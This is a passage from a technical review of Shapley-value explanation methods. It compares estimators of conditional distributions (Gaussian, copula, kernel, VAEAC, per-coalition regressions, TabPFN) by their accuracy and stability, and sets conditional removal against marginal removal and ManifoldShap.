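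The average error is enough for global importance, which is itself an average over the population. Gnasso's proof averages the error in $v(S)$ under the fitted distribution, whereas the chain rule averages under the true one. Swapping two steps of the proof fixes this mismatch without changing the constant. No similar fix exists for a local score, because it depends on the conditional distributions at one input.

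In the example with $f=2x_1$, the error is larger for people with unusual values of $X_2$. Estimating a correlation of 0.8 as 0.6 gives a joint divergence of 0.10. The conditional divergence given $X_2=x_2$ is about $0.069+0.031x_2^2$, so it is 0.10 at $x_2=1$ but 0.35 at $x_2=3$. The shift in $v(\{2\})$ is 0.4 at $x_2=1$ and 1.2 at $x_2=3$.

The problem can be even worse for rare categories. Suppose that 1% of patients carry a gene variant ($X_1=1$) and that a blood marker is high ($X_2=1$) in 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. The model is $f=x_2$. The analyst's sampler draws a high marker 10% of the time for all patients. The conditional divergence is 1.76 for carriers and zero for everyone else, so the joint divergence is only 0.018. Using the joint divergence in Pinsker's inequality would wrongly limit the error in carriers' $v(\{1\})$ to 0.094, when the actual error is 0.8.

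For a carrier with a high marker, the correct scores are 0.396 for the variant and 0.496 for the marker. With the fitted sampler, and the average prediction of 0.108 taken from the data, they become $-0.004$ and $0.896$, so the explanation gives the variant almost no role. The sampler's average divergence was low, but nearly all of it came from the people for whom the variant matters.

The effect on global importance is much smaller in absolute terms. Assume that the analyst averages over the real population and uses the fitted distribution only to compute $\hat v(S)$. Since $v(S)$ is the best prediction of $f(X)$ from $X_S$ under squared error,

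$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2\bigr].$$

A local score's error is proportional to the error in $v(S)$, whereas the error in $V(S)$ is proportional to the square of that error. For the gene variant, the mean squared error in $v(\{1\})$ is $0.01\times0.8^2=0.0064$. Half of that, 0.0032, moves from the variant's importance to the marker's. This is all of the variant's importance but only a small part of the total, 0.096.

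## How conditional distributions are estimated and how far off they are

An analyst can estimate $v(S)$ by sampling or by regression. Sampling means averaging the model's predictions over draws from a conditional sampler. Any regression of the model's output on the known features estimates $v(S)$ directly, without estimating the conditional distribution, because $v(S)$ is the best prediction of $f(X)$ from $X_S$ under squared error. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared 20 estimators of both kinds, each of which introduces its own error.

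### Samplers

The simplest sampler takes the removed features from a random training row and ignores the values of the known ones. This independence method is the same as marginal removal, so it is inaccurate when the features are dependent. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which two features record the same quantity in different units, with $X_1=2X_2$. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ on every possible input. At $(2,1)$, with both means at zero, the independence method gives scores of 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. The correct conditional scores are 10.5 for each feature in both models.

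The Gaussian sampler estimates a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data, then draws the removed features from a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } \mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The conditional mean is a linear function of the known values, and the conditional covariance does not depend on them. Real data often violate both restrictions. The sampler also can't handle categorical features unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

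A Gaussian copula drops the assumption that each feature is Gaussian but still assumes Gaussian dependence between them. It converts each feature to a standard normal scale using the feature's empirical distribution, samples from a conditional Gaussian on that scale, and converts the draws back, so skewed features keep their shape. In the earlier example with $X_2=X_1^2$, the plain Gaussian sampler draws impossible negative values of $X_2$ about 24% of the time, and the copula never does. But the correlation is also zero on the normal scale, because positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel, so when $X_1=2$ the copula's draws of $X_2$ still average about 1 instead of 4.

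A vine copula builds the joint dependence from copulas for pairs of features, some of them conditional on other features. Each pair's copula can have its own form, so a flexible vine could follow the parabola. To keep the fitting manageable, analysts usually assume that a conditional pair's copula is the same for all values of the conditioning features. If the strength of the dependence varies with those values, this assumption causes an error that more data won't remove. Olsen and colleagues did not test vine copulas.

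The kernel-weighted empirical estimator, from Aas and colleagues, gives more weight to training rows that resemble $x$ on the known features. It computes each row's Mahalanobis distance $D$ from $x$, which accounts for the features' scales and correlations, and gives the row the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. It then averages the predictions over the rows with the largest weights, using enough rows to cover, say, 95% of the total weight. With a very large bandwidth $\sigma$ this becomes the independence method, and with a very small one it relies on the nearest row or two.

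VAEAC, a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, is a neural network that learns to fill in randomly masked features from the remaining ones. One network can sample for every coalition, and it handles both categorical and numerical features. It doesn't require choosing a distribution family such as the Gaussian, but it can underfit or overfit. Conditional inference trees, which are also flexible, group the training rows by the values of the known features and draw from the group that $x$ falls into, but they need a new tree for each coalition.

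### Regressions

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition of $d$ features takes $2^d-2$ fits, which is 254 for 8 features and 16,382 for 14. Each regression estimates only the average prediction given the coalition's features, not the whole distribution of the removed features, but it can have the wrong functional form for that average. For example, let $f=x_1x_2$, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. The average prediction given $x_1$ is $0.5x_1^2$, which is 2 at $x_1=2$. A linear regression of $f$ on $x_1$ has a slope of zero and returns 0.5 everywhere.

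Surrogate regression uses a single model for all coalitions. The analyst replaces removed features with zeros and adds one indicator column per feature to distinguish removed values from real zeros. Listing every row under every coalition turns 1,000 rows of 8 features into 254,000 rows, and 1,000 rows of 16 features into 65,534,000. Neural networks can avoid the full list by training on random coalitions. Frye and colleagues drew coalitions according to their Shapley weights. Olsen and colleagues include each feature with probability one half and pair each coalition with its complement, and their network was usually the more accurate of the two. A surrogate has to approximate a different function for each coalition, so too little capacity or training can distort its estimates for many coalitions at once.

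TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of model. Its developers pretrained it on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes the training rows and the new rows together as input and predicts the new outcomes without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* applies it to each coalition $S$ by supplying only the columns in $S$, with $f(x)$ as the outcome. This makes it computationally feasible to run a separate deep-learning regression for every coalition.

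### TreeSHAP's use of the tree

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP estimates conditional distributions from the tree it explains. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches $x$. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a tree splits at $X_1=10$, the algorithm treats $X_1=8$ only as the weaker condition $X_1<10$. The tree in their example has no other split, so the prediction is the same throughout the branch and the weaker condition causes no error. The error appears when the tree also splits on a feature that depends on $X_1$.

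The error can be large. In the earlier example, 90% of people with a gene variant have a high blood marker, and the model returns the marker. Suppose the model is a tree whose only split is on the marker. Knowing that a patient carries the variant does not change the path through the tree, so TreeSHAP sets $v(\{1\})$ to the overall average of 0.108 instead of the correct 0.9. For a carrier with a high marker, the variant then scores 0 instead of 0.396, and the marker scores 0.892 instead of 0.496.

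Now suppose the tree splits on the variant first and then on the marker in both branches. It makes the same predictions, but 90% of the training rows in the carriers' branch have a high marker, so TreeSHAP gets both scores right. The scores therefore depend on the tree's structure as well as on the function it computes.

### The trade-off between two kinds of error

Zhao and colleagues split the error into observation bias, which comes from limited data, and structural bias, which comes from the estimator's assumptions. This distinction helps to sort these estimators. Reducing one bias usually increases the other, because an estimator with weaker assumptions has more to learn from the same data.

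The kernel estimator shows the trade-off clearly. Let two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8, and suppose the analyst uses 1,000 rows to estimate the mean of $X_2$ at $X_1=2$. The right answer is 1.6. If every row keeps its kernel weight, theory gives approximately these errors:

| Bandwidth | Effective number of rows | Structural error | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
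| 0.5 | 145 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The estimate with the wide bandwidth is stable but too low, because it includes many rows with smaller values of $X_1$. Conditioning on more features leaves far fewer similar rows. With five independent standard normal features, only about 8 rows in 1,000 are within 0.5 of the average on all five.

Zhao and colleagues call scores with a large observation bias "over-informative", since they can credit irrelevant features, and scores with a large structural bias "under-informative", since they can miss information that features share. To test for under-informative scores, they explained 100 predictions from each of two boosted-tree models. One predicted bicycle rentals from data that included the actual and "feels like" temperatures, which had a correlation of 0.99. TreeSHAP and four methods with fixed removal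 distributions gave the actual temperature much higher scores, while a surrogate network gave the two similar scores. The other model predicted income from census data that listed weekly working time in both hours and minutes. The same five methods gave all the credit to hours, while the surrogate gave some to minutes but not an equal share, so it reduced the structural bias without removing it.

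The surrogate did worse on observation bias. Zhao and colleagues recomputed the scores with samples of 10 to 10,000 rows and compared them with scores from the full training set. Scores from the marginal and other simple random removal distributions stabilized by 1,000 rows, but on the census data the surrogate still had much higher error than these distributions at 10,000. The comparison treats the full training set as infinite, so it leaves out any noise that remains at that size.

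The experiment also included a pure noise feature, which was centred on 10 with probability 0.001 and on 0 otherwise. The surrogate gave this feature high scores when its value was near 10. The two training sets would have contained only about 15 and 33 rows with such values, too few for the network to learn that the feature was irrelevant there.

### Accuracy when the truth is known

To measure errors in the scores, Olsen and colleagues simulated data with known conditional distributions. The data had eight Gaussian features, where features $i$ and $j$ had correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcomes ranged from a linear function of the features to one with cosines and nonlinear interactions. The researchers fitted predictive models to 1,000 rows, explained 250 new predictions, and computed the mean absolute error between the estimated and true Shapley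 values.

For the linear function with dependent features, a separate linear regression per coalition was the most accurate method. It did poorly once the function included interactions, for the reason given above for $f=x_1x_2$. With interactions, the Gaussian, copula, and closely related generalized hyperbolic samplers did best at every positive $\rho$. Among the other methods, flexible samplers such as VAEAC did well at low to moderate dependence. At $\rho=0.9$ they were less accurate than separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth curves fitted to weighted sums of the features. Assuming independence was accurate at $\rho=0$ but often the worst method at high dependence.

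The Gaussian samplers did well on Gaussian data, as expected. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with skewed, heavy-tailed features from a Burr distribution, a sampler that assumed this distribution came first, VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian sampler did worse than before. Changing the number of training rows hardly affected the rankings, except that the independence method did relatively better with only 100 rows. The comparison favours regression in one respect, because the researchers tuned the settings of the regressions but not those of the samplers.

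The methods also differed greatly in computing time. With 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions, explaining 250 predictions requires 15,875,000 evaluations of the model. In an experiment with nonlinear interactions, the Gaussian sampler took 37 minutes of processor time. The projection pursuit regressions took 100 seconds, nearly all of it for training, so explaining further predictions would be almost instant. The two surrogate networks took 7.5 and 14 hours.

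Average errors hide large differences between observations. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) plots the error for each test observation in one of these experiments, with $\rho=0.5$. The largest errors were for the observations furthest from the centre of the training data, and these were mostly the same observations for every method. Methods that assumed the correct family of distributions had smaller errors for these observations, but they were still larger than the errors near the centre.

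Two things probably explain the larger absolute errors at the edge of the training data. Training rows are sparse there, so the estimators have little data for learning how features depend on each other. Observations with extreme predictions also have larger Shapley values, so their absolute errors can be larger. Relative to the size of the Shapley values, errors can therefore be worse for predictions near the average. In three examples that Olsen examined closely, most methods still identified the influential features, so the errors matter more to readers who use the values themselves than to those who only want a rough ranking.

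The same pattern appears in the kernel example, where a bandwidth of 0.5 shrinks the estimated mean of $X_2$ from $0.8x_1$ to $0.64x_1$. The error is 0.16 at $x_1=1$ and 0.48 at $x_1=3$, even with unlimited data.

### Ranking estimators when the truth is unknown

With real data, an analyst can't compute the error in the scores. Frye and colleagues proposed a substitute, the average squared gap between the full prediction and the estimated value function on $n$ held-out rows:

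$$\frac{1}{2^d-2}\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\subsetneq D}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

As the previous section showed, the expected gap for each coalition is an unknown constant, $\mathbb E[(f(X)-v(S))^2]$, plus the estimation error, $\mathbb E[(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2]$. The cross term vanishes because $f(X)-v(S)$ averages to zero once $X_S$ is known. The constant measures how much the prediction varies when only the features in $S$ are known, and it is the same for every estimator. The gap has to be computed on held-out rows, because an estimator that memorised its training rows could reproduce $f(x)$ on them and get a gap of zero.

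The difference between two estimators' gaps estimates the difference in their estimation error, but even the estimator with the lowest gap may have a large error. Because the constant cannot be negative, an estimator's gap is an upper limit on its error. The amount by which its gap exceeds the lowest gap is a lower limit. Both limits are subject to noise from the test sample.

Olsen and colleagues computed the gap for four public data sets, and the TabPFN study reused their data, splits and predictive models. The table shows some of the results, and lower values are better. The TabPFN rows use the default version 2.5 and average eight passes through the network.

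| Estimator | Abalone age, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine quality, 11 features | Adult income, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel-weighted | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
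| Separate random forest | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate network of Olsen and colleagues | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.137 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| Surrogate TabPFN, one per coalition size | 1.163 | 0.155 | 0.148 | – |
| Surrogate TabPFN, direct | 6.501 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Ignoring dependence gave large errors on the abalone data, where the shellfish's size and weight measurements have an average correlation of 0.89. The gap for the independence method is 7.54 larger than TabPFN's, so the independence method's estimates of $v(S)$ were typically wrong by at least 2.7 years of age. On the diabetes data, where the features look roughly Gaussian, the Gaussian sampler nearly matched the best methods.

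The wine and income models were tree ensembles, and tree-based regressions explained them best. These results support Olsen and colleagues' recommendation to choose a regression similar in form to the predictive model. The differences between the best methods on the income data are weak evidence, though, because the test set contained only 162 people.

Separate TabPFN had the smallest gap on the abalone and diabetes data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes it as only marginally worse than the best method on the other datasets. That is fair for income but not for wine, where its gap was twice the random forest's and no better than the gap from assuming independence. By the limits above, its root-mean-square error in $v(S)$ for wine was roughly 0.27 to 0.38 points on a ten-point quality scale. A version with additional training on real data reduced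 the wine gap to 0.129, still far above the random forest's 0.071.

TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On a version of the abalone data that included sex as an eighth feature, the gap was about 3% smaller with TabPFN than with VAEAC, and the run took 4 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours. On the income data, TabPFN took about three days, compared with 35 days for CatBoost. These comparisons somewhat overstate the speedup, because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the older results are CPU times. Using one pass instead of eight cut the income run to about 11 hours with no visible loss of accuracy.

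TabPFN's surrogate versions were weaker. The direct version gives TabPFN the complete training data once and marks the removed features as missing in the rows to be predicted. It did worse than independence on three of the four data sets in the table, probably because few of the synthetic data sets used to train TabPFN had whole columns missing.

Including rows with missing columns in the training data helped a lot, but TabPFN 2.5 accepts only 50,000 rows by default, or about three per coalition with 14 features. Using a separate set of rows for each coalition size raises this to about 15 for coalitions of seven features, the most common size. This version beat every older method on abalone but not on diabetes or wine. On abalone it took over an hour, while separate TabPFN took less than two minutes.

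A low gap also doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The gap counts all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine features account for 2% of the gap but 22% of the Shapley weight on partial coalitions. Errors in $v(S)$ can also cancel in a Shapley value. Olsen and colleagues could compute both measures in their simulations, and found that the gap and the error in the scores gave similar but not identical rankings.

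### Measuring distribution drift

The held-out gap depends on the predictive model. To examine a removal distribution on its own, Zhao and colleagues measure how far it moves the data from the real distribution, which they call distribution drift. They pick a random coalition size from 0 to $d-1$, then a random coalition $S$ of that size. They keep a real row's values for the features in $S$ and draw the rest from the removal distribution. A classifier then estimates the probability that a row is real. They measure drift as the total variation distance between the distributions of the classifier's scores for real rows and for these hybrid rows.

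Four removal distributions that ignore the known features were tested. The table also gives the share of hybrid rows that the classifier scored as less than 30% likely to be real.

| Removal distribution | Bicycles: drift | Bicycles: share below 30% | Census: drift | Census: share below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.58 | 54% | 0.52 | 45% |
| Fixed baseline | 0.70 | 67% | 0.80 | 76% |
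| Each feature drawn separately | 0.77 | 76% | 0.73 | 69% |
| Uniform | 0.87 | 87% | 0.90 | 90% |

Marginal removal drifted least because it takes the values of all the removed features from a single row, which preserves the dependence among them and breaks only their dependence on the known features. Even so, about half of its hybrid rows looked unrealistic.

The true drift may be larger than these figures. Reducing a row to a single score can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create any, so apart from estimation noise the measure is a lower bound on the drift. The researchers also trained the classifier only on uniform hybrids, so it may have missed subtler faults in the other hybrids. However, the error in an attribution also depends on the model. The formula for $\Delta(S)$ in the previous section shows that a badly drawn feature does no harm if the model ignores it.

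The same test could be applied to a fitted conditional sampler. If a good classifier can't distinguish its hybrid rows from real ones, the sampler is probably close to the true conditional distributions on average, though it could still be badly wrong for a rare group of people.

### What bootstrap spread can reveal

Analysts often judge the reliability of attributions by repeating them on resampled data. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw many bootstrap samples, refit the predictive model to each, and compute SHAP values for the rows left out. For each feature they add up the absolute scores in a run. If $P_0$ is the share of runs in which this total is zero, $m$ is the median of the other totals and $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, the feature's robust score is

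$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

The score is higher for features that contribute often, strongly and consistently. In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 features, 10 of which carried a signal, a single SHAP run gave the feature with the strongest signal a score of zero and ranked it 669th. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, that feature ranked first, and eight of the ten signal features were in the top 12. With ten runs, eight were also in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked signal feature was 317th, compared with 85th with 1,000 runs.

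Resampling therefore helps with instability in the data and the fitted model, but it can't reveal an error that every run shares. If each resample's score is the correct score plus a common bias plus noise, the spread between runs reflects only the noise. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this spread captures variation in the observation bias but not the structural bias.

If $X_2=X_1^2$ again, with $X_1$ standard normal, the correct conditional scores for the model $f=x_2$ at the input $(2,4)$ are 1.5 for each feature. A Gaussian sampler gives scores of about 0 and 3 because it misses the dependence. With 1,000 rows, bootstrap scores for feature 1 would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. More rows would narrow that spread without removing the bias, so a confidence interval has to account for both. The robust score can even favour such an error, because it divides by $s$, which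 is small for a rigid estimator.

Trying an estimator with different assumptions can reveal the problem. In this example, the held-out gap for the coalition $\{1\}$ is about 2 with the Gaussian sampler and close to 0 with any regression flexible enough to fit a parabola.

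## Conditional and marginal removal break under different errors

An analyst who distrusts every available estimate of the conditional distribution can use marginal removal, which doesn't need one. But marginal scores have another source of error, because they depend on the model's predictions for combinations of features that may never occur. Which method is safer depends on whether the input, the model or the data distribution is likely to change or be wrong.

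### Changes to the input

Two nearly identical loan applicants should get nearly identical explanations. Lin and colleagues bound how far the scores can move when the input moves from $x$ to $x'$. For Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;g\;\|x-x'\|_2,$$

where $g=L$ for marginal removal and $g=L+2BM$ for conditional removal. As before, $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant and $B$ is a limit on $|f|$. The new constant $M$ describes how fast the conditional distributions change: moving the known values by a distance $t$ changes the distribution of the removed features by at most $Mt$ in total variation distance.

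The extra term arises because the draws change between $x$ and $x'$ under conditional removal. Marginal removal averages over the same draws at both points, so only the known values change and no prediction changes by more than $L\|x-x'\|_2$. By the inequality given earlier for a wrong sampler, changing the draws adds at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions.

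If the features are independent, $M=0$ and the two rules are equally stable. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues show that the bound holds with

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho>0$, this simplifies to $\sqrt{\rho/(2(1-\rho^2))}$. The smallest constant that works in this case is $\rho/\sqrt{2\pi(1-\rho^2)}$, from the exact distance between two Gaussians with the same variance.

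| Correlation | $M$ from Lin and colleagues' formula | Smallest valid $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 2.80 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 8.91 |

Both columns go to infinity as the correlation approaches 1, mainly because of total variation distance. When two features are perfectly correlated, each conditional distribution is a single point, and the total variation distance between two different points is 1 however close they are. Lin and colleagues attribute their infinite bound to Pinsker's inequality, which explains only the gap between the columns, since both go to infinity.

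For a model whose output changes gradually, the Wasserstein argument gives a much better bound. Moving $x_2$ by $t$ shifts the conditional mean of $X_1$ by $\rho t$ and does not change its spread. Pairing each old draw with one shifted by $\rho t$ moves the model's input by $t\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, so $v(\{2\})$ changes by at most $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,t$. In this example, conditional removal's constant is therefore at most 1.41 times marginal removal's, even at $\rho=1$. The values in the table matter more for models whose output jumps, such as trees.

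With three or more features, near-collinearity can make conditional scores unstable even for a smooth model. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and $X_3$ is their difference, rescaled to have variance 1. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 while holding $x_2$ fixed raises the implied value of $X_3$ by 0.71. For the model $f=x_3$, $v(\{1,2\})$ then rises by 0.71 under conditional removal and doesn't change under marginal removal. The conditional answer is correct, but a measurement error of 0.1 in $x_1$ will appear magnified in the score.

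Lin and colleagues checked their theorem on four Gaussian features, two of them correlated, with a logistic regression trained on 500 rows. They explained 50 test inputs before and after changing them randomly by a distance of up to 2. The largest changes in the Shapley values stayed below the bounds for every removal rule. They were larger for conditional removal than for marginal removal, and grew as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. The bounds were loose because $L$ and $B$ are worst cases over all inputs. The check used the exact conditional distributions, so it excluded estimation error.

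### Changes to the model

The ranking reverses when the model changes and the input stays fixed. Lin and colleagues' second theorem bounds the change in the scores by

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;\sup|f-f'|.$$

The supremum, or largest difference, is taken over all inputs for marginal removal, including impossible ones, but only over inputs that can occur for conditional removal. A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore make marginal scores misleading about how it treats real cases.

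The synthetic check for this theorem used the same four features and two logistic regressions, with coefficients $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$. When the first two features are identical, both models make the same prediction for every real row. Their conditional Shapley values were almost the same, but their marginal Shapley values could differ greatly because one model doesn't use feature 2 and the other doesn't use feature 1. As the correlation fell, the two models' predictions differed more often on real rows and the advantage of conditional removal shrank.

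This protection depends on having the right conditional distribution. A lemma in the same paper covers any removal distribution, including a fitted one. Let $Q$ be the probability that a draw, combined with the known values, gives a realistic input. Then

$$|v_f(S)-v_{f'}(S)|\le Q\,\sup_{\text{realistic}}|f-f'|+2B\,(1-Q).$$

If two models output probabilities and agree on all realistic inputs, their values can still differ by up to $1-Q$. If 5% of a sampler's draws are unrealistic, for example, the values can differ by up to 0.05. In the earlier example with $X_2=X_1^2$, a Gaussian sampler almost never lands exactly on the parabola, so $Q=0$ and its "conditional" scores are no better protected than marginal ones.

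Regression estimators avoid this problem because they learn $v(S)$ only from the model's predictions on real rows. Two models that agree on those rows and on the input being explained get the same scores if the analyst fits both regressions in the same way, even if the regression is badly misspecified. An analyst who chooses conditional removal to avoid dependence on unrealistic inputs therefore has a reason to prefer regression to sampling, apart from the accuracy comparisons in the previous section.

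### Average changes over the population

The largest difference between two models is a strict measure, since the models may differ a lot on a handful of rows and hardly at all elsewhere. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use averages instead. They treat an explanation method as an operator, a map that takes a model and returns its scores for a random input. The operator is continuous if a small change in the model guarantees a small change in the scores. Whether it is continuous depends on how one measures the change in the model.

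For conditional Shapley values they prove

$$\sum_j\mathbb E\bigl[(\phi_j(f_1,X)-\phi_j(f_2,X))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[(f_1(X)-f_2(X))^2\bigr].$$

If two models' predictions differ by 0.01 in root mean square on the real population, each feature's conditional scores differ by at most 0.01 in root mean square. This bound is the same regardless of the number of features or how strongly they depend on each other.

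For marginal Shapley values, a similar guarantee requires comparing the models on hybrid rows, which take the features in a random coalition from one random row and the remaining features from another. Marginal scores are continuous in the average squared difference between the models' predictions on these rows. A standard test set contains only real rows, and a small difference in predictions on those may not guarantee similar marginal scores.

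The guarantee can fail in two ways. If hybrid rows can fall where real rows never do, two models with identical predictions on the whole population can have different marginal scores. If all hybrid rows are possible but some are far rarer in reality than among the hybrids, the scores can change by an arbitrarily large multiple of the change in predictions. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a condition for this based on how much more often independent draws of two features fall in some rectangle than real pairs do.

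Strong dependence makes the condition easy to meet, but any two positively correlated Gaussian features also meet it. At a correlation of 0.5, about 3% of real rows with $X_1>3$ have $X_2<0$, compared with half of the hybrid rows. As the cutoff for $X_1$ rises, the real share falls towards zero while the hybrid share stays at one half. A model that is nonzero only where $X_1$ is above the cutoff and $X_2$ is negative can have marginal scores that are large relative to its predictions on real rows. Few trained models look like this, so the theorem alone is weak evidence that marginal scores are unstable in practice.

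Miroshnikov and colleagues' linear example is more realistic. Two features measure the same standard normal quantity with independent noise, and a third is unrelated. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the first two features have a correlation of 0.99. The table gives root-mean-square differences between the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$.

| Quantity | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
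| Predictions on real rows | 0.14 |
| Conditional score of feature 1 or 2 | 0.07 |
| Marginal score of feature 1 or 2 | 1.00 |

Less noise would shrink the first two differences to zero but leave the marginal one at about 1. The marginal difference matters to a company that retrains its model monthly, because ordinary variation in training can move weight between two such features. A defender of marginal removal can still reply that the second model does ignore $x_2$.

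Marginal scores can also be large when the predictions barely vary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of the model $10(x_1-x_2)$ have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Its marginal scores, $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, are typically around 10 in size and almost cancel.

### ManifoldShap

A possible compromise is to keep marginal removal but discard the unrealistic draws. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call this method ManifoldShap. The analyst chooses a region $\mathcal Z$ that covers the realistic inputs, and the value function becomes

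$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{\mathbb P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr)}.$$

This is the average prediction over the marginal draws that land in $\mathcal Z$. (The general definition also allows the features to cause one another.) If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their values differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do outside it. Among removal distributions with this guarantee, this one is as close as possible to the marginal distribution in total variation distance. That distance is the share of marginal draws that the analyst discards.

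Taufiq and colleagues prove that conditional removal lacks this guarantee. Their result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues because the two define realistic inputs differently. Lin and colleagues include every input that can occur, while $\mathcal Z$ may leave out a rare 0.1% of the population. Conditional averages still include that 0.1%, where a model with unbounded output could change by any amount. If the output is a probability, such a change shifts the overall average by at most 0.001, but the effect can be much larger for an input whose known values are rare.

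Taufiq and colleagues object mainly that conditional scores depend too much on the data distribution. They use the model $f=x_1$ with two binary features, where $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $X_2$ equals $X_1$ with probability $p$. At $x_2=1$, feature 2 has a conditional score of $\frac12(p-\frac12)$, which changes with $p$, as in the earlier binary example.

ManifoldShap is not free of this dependence. Suppose that $\mathcal Z$ contains the combinations with probability above 0.1, and the input is $(1,1)$. The score of feature 2 is then:

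| Probability of a match | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.25 |
| ManifoldShap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ManifoldShap score is unaffected by the dependence until the probability of the mismatched combinations falls below the threshold, and then it jumps past the conditional score. Most errors in the estimated probabilities would leave the score unchanged, but a small one near the threshold would change it by 0.25. At $p=1$ the compromise is the same as conditional removal. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the draws makes the scores less accurate as causal effects, especially when the realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space.

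They also ran a test with two Gaussian features, a correlation of 0.85, and the model $f=x_1$. Marginal scores ranked feature 1 first for all 500 inputs. ManifoldShap, with a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data, ranked feature 2 first for 4% of them, and conditional removal did so for more than 30%. The researchers used the exact distributions, so estimation error does not explain the conditional figure. In theory, conditional removal ranks feature 2 first for a share $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of inputs, which is 32% here and approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. The test treats marginal scores of the true function as correct, so conditional removal could not have outperformed marginal removal.

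The researchers then added $5x_2$ to the model's output outside the region. Marginal removal now ranked feature 2 first for more than half of the inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. If ManifoldShap had excluded every draw from outside the region, its figure would have stayed at 4%, so some presumably got through.

Finding the region is the method's main difficulty. Conditional removal needs a distribution for every coalition, while this method needs only one density estimate or classifier. However, that estimate must cover all $d$ features at once. For kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each training row and adds them up, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. Halving the typical error takes 8 times as many rows with 2 features, 128 times as many with 10, and 4,096 times as many with 20. Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational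 autoencoder for larger problems. It supplies a lower bound on its density estimate, and thresholding this bound gives a cautious region if the network has learned the density well, which is not guaranteed.

ManifoldShap also requires the explained input to lie inside $\mathcal Z$, so it gives no score for the most unusual inputs. Olsen found the largest errors in estimated conditional scores for these inputs.

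### Rankings of collinear features

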